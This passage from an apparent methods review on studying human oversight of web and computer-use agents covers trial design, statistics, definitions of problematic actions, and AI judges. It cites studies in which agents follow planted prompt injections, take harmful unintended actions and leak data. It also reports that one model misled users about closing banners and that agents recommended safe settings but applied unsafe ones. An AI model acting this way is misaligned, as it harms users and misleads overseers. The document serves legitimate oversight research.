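Tasks also have to rotate, because a trap is no longer new to a participant who has already met it. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) had each participant do one programming task with AI and another without. Its four sequences covered both orders of the conditions and both orders of the tasks, so neither condition was tied to one task. *Do RESTful API Design Rules Have an Impact on the Understandability* (2023) applied the same idea to 12 tasks to test whether certain design rules make descriptions of web interfaces easier to understand. Each participant saw six descriptions that followed the rules and six that broke them, and about half the participants saw each version of a given task. Showing everyone both versions would have been statistically more robust, but participants would have recognized the material.

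Counterbalancing fails if one strategy teaches participants more than another. Suppose two strategies are equally good: under either one, participants stop 40% of planted problems if they don't expect any, and 70% if they do. Approving each action exposes the problem so clearly that 90% of participants expect another. After plan review, only 30% do. Half the participants use each order, with these success rates:

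| Order | Success in first episode | Success in second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action, then plan review | 40% | 67% |
| Plan review, then approving each action | 40% | 49% |

Averaged over both positions, the success rate is 53.5% with plan review and 44.5% with approval of each action. Plan review looks nine percentage points better because it more often came after approval of each action, from which participants learned what to look for. Researchers can check for this by comparing only first episodes, where both strategies have a 40% success rate. That comparison is much less precise because it uses half the data and compares different people. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* analyzes both first and repeated attempts for this reason, but it had 12 participants and three conditions, so only four people on average started with each condition.

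Conditions can differ in time of day even when participants are randomly assigned to them. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment at the clothing company Gap Inc., randomly assigned pairs of employees to a treatment or control group, but held all control sessions in the morning and all treatment sessions in the afternoon. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation. Randomization made the groups comparable, but it can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the time of day.

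The same difficulty arises when researchers compare types of task. Suppose a study finds that people trust plan review less when the stakes are high. If the high-stakes tasks all contain hidden prompt injections and the low-stakes tasks all contain pre-ticked boxes, the difference may come from the type of attack rather than the stakes. Adding participants would not solve this. The researchers would need more than one task for each of the four combinations of stakes and attack type, because with a single task, one unusual website could determine the result for that combination.

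### Tasks are a sample too

Researchers routinely treat participants as a sample of people. If 48 participants do better with plan review, the analysis tests whether another 48 probably would too. The study's six tasks are also a sample of the tasks that people give to agents. Plan review might help a lot with loan quotes and not at all with hotel bookings, so another six tasks could give a different result even with the same participants.

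Psychologists have known about this problem since at least the 1970s, because they often show people words or faces and want to draw conclusions about words or faces in general. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) calls it "pervasive but largely ignored". A factor is random if the researchers want to generalize beyond the cases they used. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) warns that treating only participants as random can produce far too many false positives when stimuli vary too.

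The size of the problem is easiest to see in the simplest balanced design. Each of *p* people does each of *t* tasks once, with half the tasks under each of two strategies. For every task, half the people use one strategy and half use the other. In the model used by Judd and colleagues, the variance of the estimated difference between the strategies is then:

*s*ₚ²/*p* + *s*ₜ²/*t* + 4*s*ₑ²/(*pt*)

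Here *s*ₚ is the standard deviation, across people, of the true difference between the strategies. If plan review helps everyone equally, *s*ₚ is zero. Likewise, *s*ₜ is the standard deviation of that difference across tasks. The remaining variation in a single episode is *s*ₑ, which includes the agent's luck and the participant's momentary attention. It has a factor of 4 because the average for each strategy comes from only half of the *pt* episodes, and the errors in both averages add up. (Judd and colleagues code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their standard deviations for people and tasks are half of *s*ₚ and *s*ₜ.)

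A person's general vigilance cancels out of the formula because everyone uses both strategies equally often. A task's general difficulty cancels out in the same way.

Suppose *s*ₜ is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. If plan review lowers the rate of completed harm by 10 points on average and its effect follows a bell curve across tasks, it raises that rate on about a quarter of them. With six tasks, the task term is 0.15²/6, or 0.00375. Its square root is about 0.061, so the standard error can't fall below that however many people take part. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, or at least 12 points, so an observed reduction of 10 points would be compatible with no average effect.

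The table adds assumed values of 0.15 for *s*ₚ and 0.45 for *s*ₑ.

| People | Tasks in the study | Tasks per person | Standard error | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 | 6 | 0.084 | 16.4 points |
| 480 | 6 | 6 | 0.064 | 12.5 points |
| Unlimited | 6 | 6 | 0.061 | 12.0 points |
| 48 | 12 | 12 | 0.061 | 12.0 points |
| 48 | 24 | 6 | 0.065 | 12.7 points |

Doubling the number of tasks is as useful here as recruiting an unlimited number of people. In the last row, each participant still does only six tasks, drawn from a pool of 24, so the researchers run no more episodes than in the first row. The interval is nearly a quarter narrower, but the researchers have more work to do writing the tasks, planting the problems and checking the websites every morning.

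These intervals are somewhat too narrow because researchers have to estimate *s*ₜ. With unlimited people and six tasks, they would have six exact differences, one per task. An interval based on six numbers uses a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96, which gives about 16 points either way.

If the analysis ignores differences between tasks, adding people makes false positives more likely. Take the same assumed values, but suppose the strategies are equally good on average across all tasks. With 48 people and six tasks, an analysis without the task term would produce a statistically significant difference about 18% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 480 people, it would do so about 58% of the time. The differences would be real for those six tasks, and a large sample would allow precise estimates of them, but it would be a mistake to present them as differences between the strategies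 in general.

A statistical model can treat tasks as random even though researchers choose them by hand rather than sampling them at random. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that strictly random selection isn't necessary, because treating stimuli as random only reflects that the researcher could have chosen others. Participants recruited online aren't a random sample of humanity either. But choosing tasks by hand still limits the conclusions. If a team chooses tasks in which a trap is easy to plant, its results apply to tasks of that kind, and no statistical model can extend them to ordinary browsing.

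Tasks can be sampled from a larger set. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) started from an existing benchmark, picked frequently visited websites in several categories and drew one task at random for each site. They gave these ten tasks to 20 people, who also did ten tasks of their own choice. Letting participants choose tasks adds much variety, since 20 people can bring 200 different ones. But each task then occurs under only one strategy, so differences in task difficulty no longer cancel out when strategies are compared. Participants in such a comparison should also name their tasks before they learn which strategy they will use, because they might otherwise save the easy ones for a strategy they distrust.

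A small task set can be enough for finding out where new users get stuck. For example, in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people thought aloud while each attempting two of three tasks with one of two commercial agents. This design would be a poor basis for deciding which agent is better, because with three tasks and the same *s*ₜ, the task term alone adds 17 points of uncertainty in each direction.

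Comparisons between types of task are even less precise. If three of the six tasks have high stakes and three have low stakes, no task appears at both levels, so the comparison also includes differences in the tasks' general difficulty. If difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for the effect of stakes extends at least 32 points either way.

Having each participant use only one strategy avoids carry-over but makes the estimate less precise, because differences in general vigilance no longer cancel out. The same approach shows that they add 4*s*ᵥ²/*p* to the variance, where *s*ᵥ is the standard deviation of vigilance across people. If *s*ᵥ is 0.2, the interval for 48 people and six tasks widens from 16 to 20 points, and researchers would need about 97 people to match the original precision. Using one strategy per person may well still be worthwhile in a study of planted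 problems, because the results show the extra uncertainty but often don't reveal bias from carry-over.

### Models for yes-or-no outcomes

The formula treats results as averages, but whether a problematic action occurred is a yes-or-no outcome. The standard tool for such data is a mixed-effects logistic regression. "Mixed" means that the model combines fixed effects, such as the oversight strategy, with random effects, such as people and tasks. "Logistic" means that it works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of the event. For person *i* on task *j*:

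log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*c*ᵢⱼ + (*u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ*c*ᵢⱼ) + (*w*ⱼ + *z*ⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ)

The code *c*ᵢⱼ is +½ for one strategy and −½ for the other, and *b*₁ is the average effect of the strategy. Each person has a general level *u*ᵢ and a departure *v*ᵢ from the average effect, and each task has a level *w*ⱼ and a departure *z*ⱼ. A model with only *u*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ allows some tasks to be harder than others, but it assumes that the strategies differ by the same amount on every task. It therefore leaves out the variation in the strategy's effect between tasks, which is what limits a study with six tasks.

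The choice of scale affects how much a strategy's effect seems to vary across tasks. Suppose a strategy lowers the rate of problematic actions on an error-prone task from 40% to 20%. The odds fall from 0.67 to 0.25, or 0.375 times their original value. On a safer task, the same factor lowers the rate from 10% to 4%. The effect is the same on both tasks in log-odds, but the reductions are 20 and 6 percentage points. Readers usually want percentage points, so researchers should convert the results back and say which tasks the figure applies to.

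Six tasks also give the model very little information about how the effect varies between tasks. Software may estimate that variation at zero, and the analysis then treats the effect as the same for every task. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with benchmark data in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They used Bayesian logistic models with cautious prior assumptions because estimates from sparse data can be unstable, especially when agents nearly always fail or succeed. A researcher with six tasks could do the same, or report the result for each task and draw no wider conclusions.

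### The agent's own randomness

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how much agents vary from run to run on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks but succeeded every time on only about 36%, so the result varied between runs on roughly four tasks in ten.

With three runs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70% of runs overall and in all three runs on 61% of tasks. If every task had the same 70% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only about 34% of tasks. Much of the variation is therefore between tasks, which is another reason to use many of them. Newer models have since been released, and they probably repeat their successes more often.

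In a small study, this randomness can create a large gap between two strategies. Suppose the agent takes a problematic action in 30% of runs on a task under either strategy. With 12 participants per strategy, the number of runs with a problematic action will differ by three or more (at least 25 percentage points) about a quarter of the time by chance alone.

Researchers can't reliably switch the randomness off. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each word, but it had to stay at 1 for GPT-5. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set it to zero for three smaller models. Two became more consistent and one became less so, but all three still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. With cosmetic changes to the environment that didn't affect the task, the share of tasks Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. The drop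 for GPT-5 was smaller and not statistically significant, and a third model, Kimi, hardly changed.

Clearer instructions helped more. Rewriting the tasks to make the criteria for success explicit raised GPT-5's share of tasks with three successes from 45% to 58%. A supervision study can likewise reduce noise by giving everyone the same carefully worded request. However, people at home write vague requests, and a supervisor may be most useful when the agent misreads one.

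Repeated runs help separate chance variation in the agent's behavior from other effects. If each participant does each task once, researchers can't tell whether an unusual episode came from the agent or from that person's reaction to that task. Participants can't repeat a task with a planted problem because they would already know about it. But researchers can run the agent alone 20 times on each task before the study to learn how often it goes wrong without supervision. These runs also show which tasks would give participants almost nothing to supervise.

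A scripted agent removes the randomness in what the agent does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), every participant dealt with the same 18 agent actions, 11 necessary for the task and 7 excessive, so everyone had the same number of chances to block an excessive action. The researchers used two orders and checked that all 121 complete submissions contained the right set of actions before applying preregistered exclusion rules. But a strategy can't change how often a scripted agent proposes excessive actions, so this design could not have detected the lower occurrence that Chen and colleagues found under plan-based strategies.

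The model can also change during a study, because a provider may replace the model behind a product name without announcing it. Alternating the strategies within each day also protects the comparison against such changes. Where possible, researchers should request a specific dated version. For every episode, they should log the model identifier that the provider returns, the settings, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the version of the surrounding software. Hardy and colleagues even count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two different models.

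Logging the scaffold, the software surrounding the model, is important because Hardy and colleagues found that changing it can alter which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. Researchers who look only at the total score from daily control runs could miss such a change, so they should compare the results task by task.

A study of one agent supports conclusions only about that agent, even with good logs and many participants. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in benchmarks. They analyzed almost 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks, each of which used only two or three scaffolds, and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by no more than about 0.1, because so much of the uncertainty came from the small number of scaffolds. Their runs had no supervisors,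 so the figure doesn't apply directly to oversight. But to claim that plan review works for computer-use agents in general, researchers still need to test it with several agents.

### The PlowPilot follow-up

Guo and colleagues made a much weaker comparison when they tested the browser extension PlowPilot. Their earlier study used CowPilot, an extension that highlights each proposed action and lets people intervene at any point. PlowPilot uses the same agent but prompts people only when a model predicts that they are likely to intervene.

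To test PlowPilot, Guo and colleagues invited back all 20 participants from the CowPilot study, and four came. They also recruited 12 people who had used neither system. All 16 followed the earlier procedure of ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, then rated PlowPilot on six seven-point scales, such as effort, control and speed. The researchers compared these ratings with the earlier ones for CowPilot and report an average improvement of 36.8%, which they attribute "solely" to the new predictive module.

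The study does not support that conclusion. The module may have been the only change to the software, but most of the people were different, and they used the websites later. The four who returned had already completed 20 tasks with an agent, and people who come back for a second study may like the system more than those who don't. Nobody was randomly assigned to either extension. Improvements in the websites, differences between the groups and enthusiasm for a new version could each have raised the ratings.

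Guo and colleagues combined the new and returning participants because a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, found no significant difference between them. But with groups of 4 and 12, the test can detect only very large differences, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the groups are alike. There are 48 ways to pair a returning participant with a new one. If there are no ties, one group would have to give the higher rating in at least 41 of those pairs for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

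The reported p-values are also odd, because they were above 0.05 for four of the scales but only above 0.01 for the other two. Those two could therefore have been below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The 12 newcomers also never used CowPilot, and they might have rated it higher than the original participants did, even if both groups rated PlowPilot identically.

The 36.8% figure is also hard to interpret. On the question of whether people finished faster than they would have alone, the average rose from 4.05 to 5.25, a gain of 30%. Numbering the same seven answers from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7 would have made the gain 39%. Reporting a difference of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale would be easier to understand.

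The improvement may not require the predictive module. Before the team adapted it to different styles of intervention, the underlying model identified only about 22% of the steps where people had intervened in the test data. People might like PlowPilot mainly because it interrupts them less often. Comparing it with a version that asks questions just as rarely, but at random moments, would show whether the timing matters.

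The follow-up shows that people can use PlowPilot on live websites. The 16 participants rated it fairly well, including 5.75 out of 7 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions. That is a good reason to compare it properly with CowPilot, and the comparison would have needed no extra sessions. Each participant could have done ten tasks with CowPilot and ten with PlowPilot, with half the participants starting on each system, and the researchers could have rotated the set tasks between the two.

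## Problematic actions: defining and counting them

Researchers who compare oversight strategies by how often the agent goes wrong must define what counts as going wrong, and a different definition can reverse the result. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, gave nine models 90 desktop tasks that tempt an agent to pursue its goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context. They scored each run on whether the agent showed an intention to do something undesirable and whether it fully carried that out. On average, the models showed such an intention in 80.8% of runs and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed undesirable intentions more often than Claude Sonnet 4 (84.4% against 65.5%) but fully carried them out less often (21.1% against 35.5%), because it often failed to finish what it had started.

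### Choices in a definition

A rule for identifying problematic actions must specify whose wishes matter, whether omissions count, what the agent could have known, and whether an action must take effect to count.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction rather than someone else's, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. An action that fails any of these conditions is misaligned. Researchers need to decide separately how to treat harm to other people. In one task from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a teacher asks the agent to paste saved feedback into a student's essay, and the feedback turns out to be abusive. Pasting it would follow the teacher's instruction but harm the student.

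Omissions are harder to count than acts because there is no limit to what an agent doesn't do. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) solves this for coding agents by listing the files that the agent must read for each task. Skipping a listed file counts as misbehavior, as does reading unlisted files. A web study could similarly list what the agent must check or change before it presses a particular button.

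Ning and colleagues judge an action before it runs, without knowledge of its consequences. Ding and colleagues require a concrete harmful outcome, so they count an agent as safe if it opens a phishing page but submits no personal data. The two approaches give different results when a page changes without the agent noticing, as in the clinic bookings that Kadu and colleagues tested. The failed bookings are problems if judged by the result, but not if judged by what was on the screen, unless the agent should have gone back to check. Researchers who use a rule based on what was "knowable" therefore have to specify how much checking they expect of the agent.

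Whether to count proposed actions or only those that took effect depends on the oversight strategy. When a participant must approve each action, researchers have to count proposed actions, because counting only those that took effect would leave out every problem the participant vetoed. They should be more careful with the agent's written reasoning, because Shayegani and colleagues saw agents recommend a safer setting and then apply the unsafe one. A sensible default is to count an action when the agent submits it for execution or approval, and to record separately whether it took effect.

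### What is not a problematic action

An agent can fail a task without doing anything problematic, for example by giving up at a CAPTCHA, or do harm while completing it. *OSGuard* (2026) adds hazards to the environment of desktop tasks without changing the original instructions, and distinguishes safe success from unsafe completion.

Detours need a similar distinction. Ning and colleagues count an inefficient or exploratory step as aligned if it is a genuine attempt at the task, but they count harmless, irrelevant actions, such as opening an unrelated application, as misaligned. Such actions make up 228 of the 1,000 misaligned actions in their benchmark, and a rule that requires a breach of the user's interests would exclude most of them.

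*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an unintended behavior as one that is unsafe, contrary to the user's intent, and caused by harmless input without an attacker. The behavior must also be goal-directed, which excludes cases where an agent means to press "Save" but hits "Delete". This exclusion makes sense for research on whether models understand what users want, since more accurate clicking will fix such slips. It makes less sense in a study of supervision, because the participant loses the file whether or not the agent meant to delete it, and had the same chance to prevent it.

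Attack success is also a separate measure from problematic actions. If an agent follows injected instructions to a fake lender's site and the participant stops it before it enters anything, the agent has acted problematically even though the attacker has gained nothing. Problematic actions can occur without an attacker, as when the agent in the loan example discloses a Social Security number.

### Hard cases

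Suppose the lender's form has a marketing consent box ticked by default, and the agent leaves it ticked. The participant will then get the advertising. Researchers can score the omission when the agent presses "next" without unticking the box. Shayegani and colleagues also test for failures of this kind, in which the agent overlooks pre-set options such as subscriptions and permission levels.

Filling in an optional Social Security field is a problematic action even if the number is correct and the user gets the requested quote, because the agent has disclosed more than the task required. Few people would object to an agent answering an optional "How did you hear about us?", so the rule should cover only a specified list of sensitive information.

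Sometimes an agent avoids a trap by luck, perhaps because it gets stuck on the page before. Nothing problematic has happened, and the participant had nothing to stop, so "no occurrence" is the right score, but that score is weak evidence of good judgment. *LPS-Bench* (2026) separately labels runs that break down before anyone can determine whether a safety violation would have followed. A participant study can record whether the agent reached the trap and report the rate of problematic actions among the episodes where it did, alongside the overall rate.

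An agent that asks before entering the number has not acted problematically. However, the participant may agree only because they think the lender requires the number. These approved disclosures are best coded separately, because the agent followed its instructions but the result may still be against the participant's interests.

A purchase can also match the wording of a request but not what the person wanted. For example, an agent asked for "the cheapest case for my phone" might buy a used one, which could be a problem or just a mismatch with a preference the person never stated. Jones and colleagues count departures from implicit intent, which they infer from context and shared human assumptions, only if the action is unsafe. For a wider rule, researchers could show the task description to people outside the study and count the purchase as problematic only if most of them object. They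 would have to do this before the sessions start, or the results could influence the rule.

### Risky steps struck out of a plan

The most important hard case arises in plan review, when a participant deletes a step such as "enter Social Security number" before the agent starts. Researchers could count this as no problematic action, or as one that the participant stopped early.

In a hypothetical study, there are 48 episodes under each of two strategies. When participants must approve each action, the agent proposes a problematic action in 24 episodes, and participants veto it in 12. When participants review the agent's plan instead, they remove a risky step in 12 episodes, which then run without trouble. In 12 other episodes, the agent takes a problematic action during execution, and participants stop it in 4.

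| | Approving each action | Plan review, deleted steps ignored | Plan review, deleted steps counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a problem | 24 of 48 (50%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |
| Problems stopped | 12 of 24 (50%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Episodes with completed harm | 12 of 48 (25%) | 8 of 48 (17%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

If steps deleted from the plan don't count as problems, plan review halves the number of problems but seems to make people worse at stopping them. If they do count, plan review has no effect on the number of problems and makes people better at stopping them. The share of episodes with completed harm is the same under both counting rules.

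The same question applies to the study by Chen and colleagues, who measured intervention success at runtime. If their participants deleted risky steps from plans, the lower occurrence of problematic actions under plan-based strategies may be partly due to successful early interventions.

There is a reasonable case for ignoring deleted steps, because an agent doesn't always do what it planned, and people may delete a step for reasons unrelated to risk. Researchers can test whether the agent would have carried out a deleted step by running the original plan without a participant. But the comparison is unfair if they count proposals under one strategy and ignore them under the other. If they record deletions as separate events, readers can see the results with deleted steps counted and with them ignored.

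### Units and denominators

Even with an agreed definition, the same log can produce very different rates of problematic actions, depending on how they are counted. In the first episode below, the agent types the Social Security number, retypes it after the page reloads, and presses "next" with the consent box ticked. In the third, it books a hotel with an unwanted insurance option still selected.

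| Episode | Task | Actions | Problematic actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan quote | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | Loan quote | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | Hotel booking | 30 | 1 |
| 4 | Hotel booking | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | Phone case | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | Phone case | 20 | 0 |

- Per action, the rate is 4 of 120, or 3%.
- Per episode, it is 2 of 6, or 33%.
- Per task, counting a task if any episode had a problem, it is 2 of 3, or 67%.

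The rate per action falls whenever the agent takes more harmless steps, so a strategy that makes the agent scroll more will look safer. The rate per task rises with the number of attempts. If the agent goes wrong in 30% of episodes, a task has a 51% chance of at least one problem after two episodes and 99% after twelve. The rate per episode is the best main measure for supervision because it has neither fault and an episode is what a participant experiences.

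Published rates often use other units. Jones and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 109 altered versions of 14 operating-system tasks. When GPT-5 revised the wording, they found harm in 72.5% of the versions and in at least one version of every task. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it if harm occurred in any run, and they reported a rate of 73.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the runs of a task were independent, the average rate for a single run could be from 35% to 73%.

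The rate depends on which cases are counted as well as on the unit. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, reports success in 81 of 328 cases (24.7%) and in 72 of 279 (25.8%). The smaller set contains only the cases eligible in all five versions of an experiment, and the paper warns against using the 24.7% figure to compare those versions. In a live web study, researchers shrink the denominator in the same way when they void episodes.

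Problems in the same episode are rarely independent. The agent in the first episode above typed the number twice because the page reloaded, so a written rule might count repeated attempts to disclose the same information as one problem. Interventions also affect the count, because a participant who ends the episode at the first problem prevents any later ones, while an inattentive participant lets them accumulate. The total number of problems therefore depends on both the agent's behavior and the participant's. Whether an episode had at least one problem depends much less on how the participant intervenes.

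The severity threshold can change the rate more than the unit of counting does. Jones and colleagues rate severity from none to critical, and counting only high and critical harms lowers their rate from 72.5% to 10.1%. A weighted score also requires choosing weights, which is arbitrary and can change which strategy looks worse. Suppose strategy A leads to ten unwanted newsletters and one irreversible disclosure, and strategy B to two newsletters and two disclosures. If a disclosure weighs ten times as much as a newsletter, A scores 20 and B scores 22. If it weighs five times as much, A scores 15 and B scores 12. Reporting reversible and irreversible problems separately avoids having to weigh one against the other.

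### Planted and natural problems

Problems that occur naturally may be too rare to study. If the agent goes wrong in 2% of ordinary episodes, 48 people doing six tasks each will see about six problems in total, or one or two for each of four strategies. Researchers therefore often plant problems, such as a hidden instruction or a deceptive form, so that they know where each problem is and can test every strategy on the same number.

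Ning and colleagues inserted problems into the agent's behavior rather than the website. They found that harm occurring without an attacker was too sporadic to collect at scale, so they had a language model choose an unintended subgoal for a normal run, such as deleting a particular file. An agent carried out the subgoal separately, and they spliced its actions into the run. The resulting set is suitable for testing detection software, but its proportion of misaligned actions (1,000 of 2,264) can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because it results from how they built the set.

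Jones and colleagues built AutoElicit to search for problems that arise without an attacker. A language model takes an ordinary computer task, proposes a plausible harm and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. Other models check that the request still sounds realistic and innocent. The agent then attempts the task, and if no harm results, the system revises the wording, up to ten times. In one case, a request to set up a restricted account led the agent to turn on password login for the whole machine.

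This shows that innocent requests can lead to serious harm, but the 72.5% is the success rate of a determined search and doesn't predict how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues first ran each original task five times and kept only tasks that caused no harm in any run, to show that the new wording was responsible for the harm. Five harmless runs are limited evidence for a single task, since an agent that causes harm 45% of the time would still complete five runs without harm about one time in twenty.

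Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, looked for problems that users had already met. They screened 1,850 Reddit posts, analyzed the 221 that were relevant, and interviewed 14 users. Their catalogue follows the agent's work through four stages:

- input, such as misunderstanding the request or planning badly
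- action, such as clicking the wrong element or failing to adapt when a page changes
- output, such as inaccurate or unsuitable results
- feedback, such as poor error handling, slow responses and high cost

The catalogue is useful for choosing tasks and writing a coding rule, although it includes slow responses and high costs, which would not normally count as problematic actions. It can't show how common each problem is, because people post about memorable failures. It also misses problems that nobody noticed. For example, a user who never learned that the Social Security number was optional would not have posted about it.

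*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary use by letting people set their own tasks on live websites and mark the steps that went wrong. Agents repeatedly had trouble with CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to web addresses. One model, DeepSeek-R1, consistently misled users about closing banners it couldn't see. Researchers who plant traps in web pages could easily overlook such false reports.

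Planted problems may also be unrealistic. Ding and colleagues criticize earlier tests in which a pop-up stayed open after the agent clicked to close it, inflating the attack's measured success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) had people attempt its altered tasks and rate them for clarity, realism and how natural the alteration seemed. Researchers should also verify that each trap loaded. *HarnessSafe* treats a control run as invalid if the intended change was not applied or cannot be verified.

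Planted traps can support a fair comparison of strategies, but researchers choose how often the traps appear, and frequent traps may make participants unusually watchful. Researchers should therefore also code every episode for problems they did not plant and report those separately.

### Coding the logs

Coders need more detailed labels than "problematic" and "not problematic". The labels in *StepSafe* (2026), which trains a monitor for agents, would make a good coding sheet. For each proposed action, the monitor decides whether to continue, ask or stop. It also records the violated constraint, the resulting harm, the source of the pressure on the agent, the timing and the earliest supporting evidence. For doubtful cases, Do and colleagues have their annotators use only evidence in the log and label excess resource use as a violation only when it is clearly unnecessary.

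Coders should not know which strategy the participant used, because they may expect one to work better. Approval screens in the log can reveal the strategy, so hiding it takes some effort. The participant's reaction can influence coders even more, since a coder who sees someone hit "pause" will look for a reason. Showing coders only the instruction, the earlier agent actions, the current page and the proposed action reduces both problems. Ning and colleagues use nearly the same information in their definition.

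Two coders who agree may have done so by chance, especially when problems are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders each flag 5 of 100 episodes, with only one in common. They agree on 92 episodes, including 91 that neither flagged. The expected agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.16.

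When Do and colleagues had AI judges code agent logs, kappa between the judges and human annotators was between −0.02 and 0.01 for two rare kinds of violation. They attribute this to the rarity of violations, which lowers kappa even when raw agreement is high. Rarity does explain the high raw agreement, but a kappa near zero still means the judges and annotators agreed no more than chance would predict about which runs contained violations.

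Annotators can agree well when the rule is clear. In the study by Ning and colleagues, three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders) of 0.84. Agreement is lower when the rule leaves more to judgment. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed only 80% of the time on whether a run was safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) rejects the assumption that there is a ground truth about which agent actions are risky. Even if there is none, researchers can apply a fixed rule consistently, but they should publish the rule and show how the results change when they drop the disputed episodes.

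### AI judges

Studies report agreement with AI judges on very different tasks, so their results are easy to misread. For example, *DailySafe* (2026), one of the newest, covers everyday interactions with a model instead of web browsing.

| Source | Who agreed | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | o4-mini and the majority of three authors | undesirable intention and completion, 48 runs | 93.75% |
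| Anupam and colleagues | GPT-4o and the original user | which of two agents did better, 25 tasks | 68% |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-4o and human experts | harm by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 250 tasks | 97.6% |
| *LPS-Bench* | two people | safety, 216 runs | 97.2% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | GPT-5.4 and individual annotators | safety, 160 runs | 78.1% |
| *DailySafe* | Claude Opus 5.5 and manual review | safety, 300 interactions | 89.7% |

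The 93.75% comes from 48 runs of a single agent, GPT-4.1. With so few runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 98%. The 68% concerns preferences rather than problems, and people making the same choice agreed with each other only 57.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% when ties were excluded, so much of the disagreement was over when to call a tie. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the judge agreed with individual annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other, and it matched 85.2% of the labels on which both annotators agreed.

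A judge's scores also depend on how it reads the log. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge that scored each step separately was more lenient and agreed less with people than a judge that read the whole run.

High overall agreement doesn't protect a comparison if the judge makes more mistakes under one strategy. If a share *p* of episodes is truly problematic, and the judge catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the measured rate is:

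*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose people review the agent's plan in 100 episodes and approve each action in another 100, and 30 episodes in each group are problematic. The judge raises no false alarms, but it catches 27 of the 30 problematic episodes under plan review and only 18 under action approval, which produces much longer logs. Action approval then appears to reduce problems by a third compared with plan review, although the true rates are equal. The judge is still right about 185 of the 200 episodes, or 92.5%, which would look reassuring in a paper. The scenario is realistic, because Do and colleagues found that their judges disagreed with people mostly on runs with exceptionally long logs.

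False alarms can also distort comparisons. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on especially risky scenarios, the evaluator that Jones and colleagues used found harm in 93.3% of operating-system scenarios and 90.0% of those spanning several applications. Human reviewers confirmed harm in only 56.7% and 80.0%, respectively, so the operating-system scenarios went from having a slightly higher rate of harm to a much lower one.

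To find what a judge missed, researchers have to check episodes it did not flag. Jones and colleagues also reviewed 50 unflagged runs and agreed with the evaluator on 98% of them. Researchers who use a judge to compare strategies need a similar check within each strategy, with enough problematic episodes to estimate how many the judge misses. A study with 48 participants and six tasks each has only 288 episodes, so it is simpler and safer for people to code them all.

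## Interventions: what counts as one, and when it has succeeded

Suppose the agent in the loan episode types the Social Security number and clicks "next", and the participant notices the mistake and presses "pause" two seconds later. The lender already has the number. A researcher who counts pauses would record a success, but one who checks what data the browser sent would record a failure. Researchers therefore need one rule for what counts as an intervention and another for when it has succeeded.

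### Which actions count

Pauses, vetoes, corrections and takeovers are easy to find in a log, but researchers need to decide in advance how to count some cases. For example, a participant might type "Does the lender really need that?" about a number, and the agent might delete the number in response. The question isn't a command, but it makes sense to count it as a correction if the agent changes course. Three presses of the pause button within five seconds should count as one intervention.

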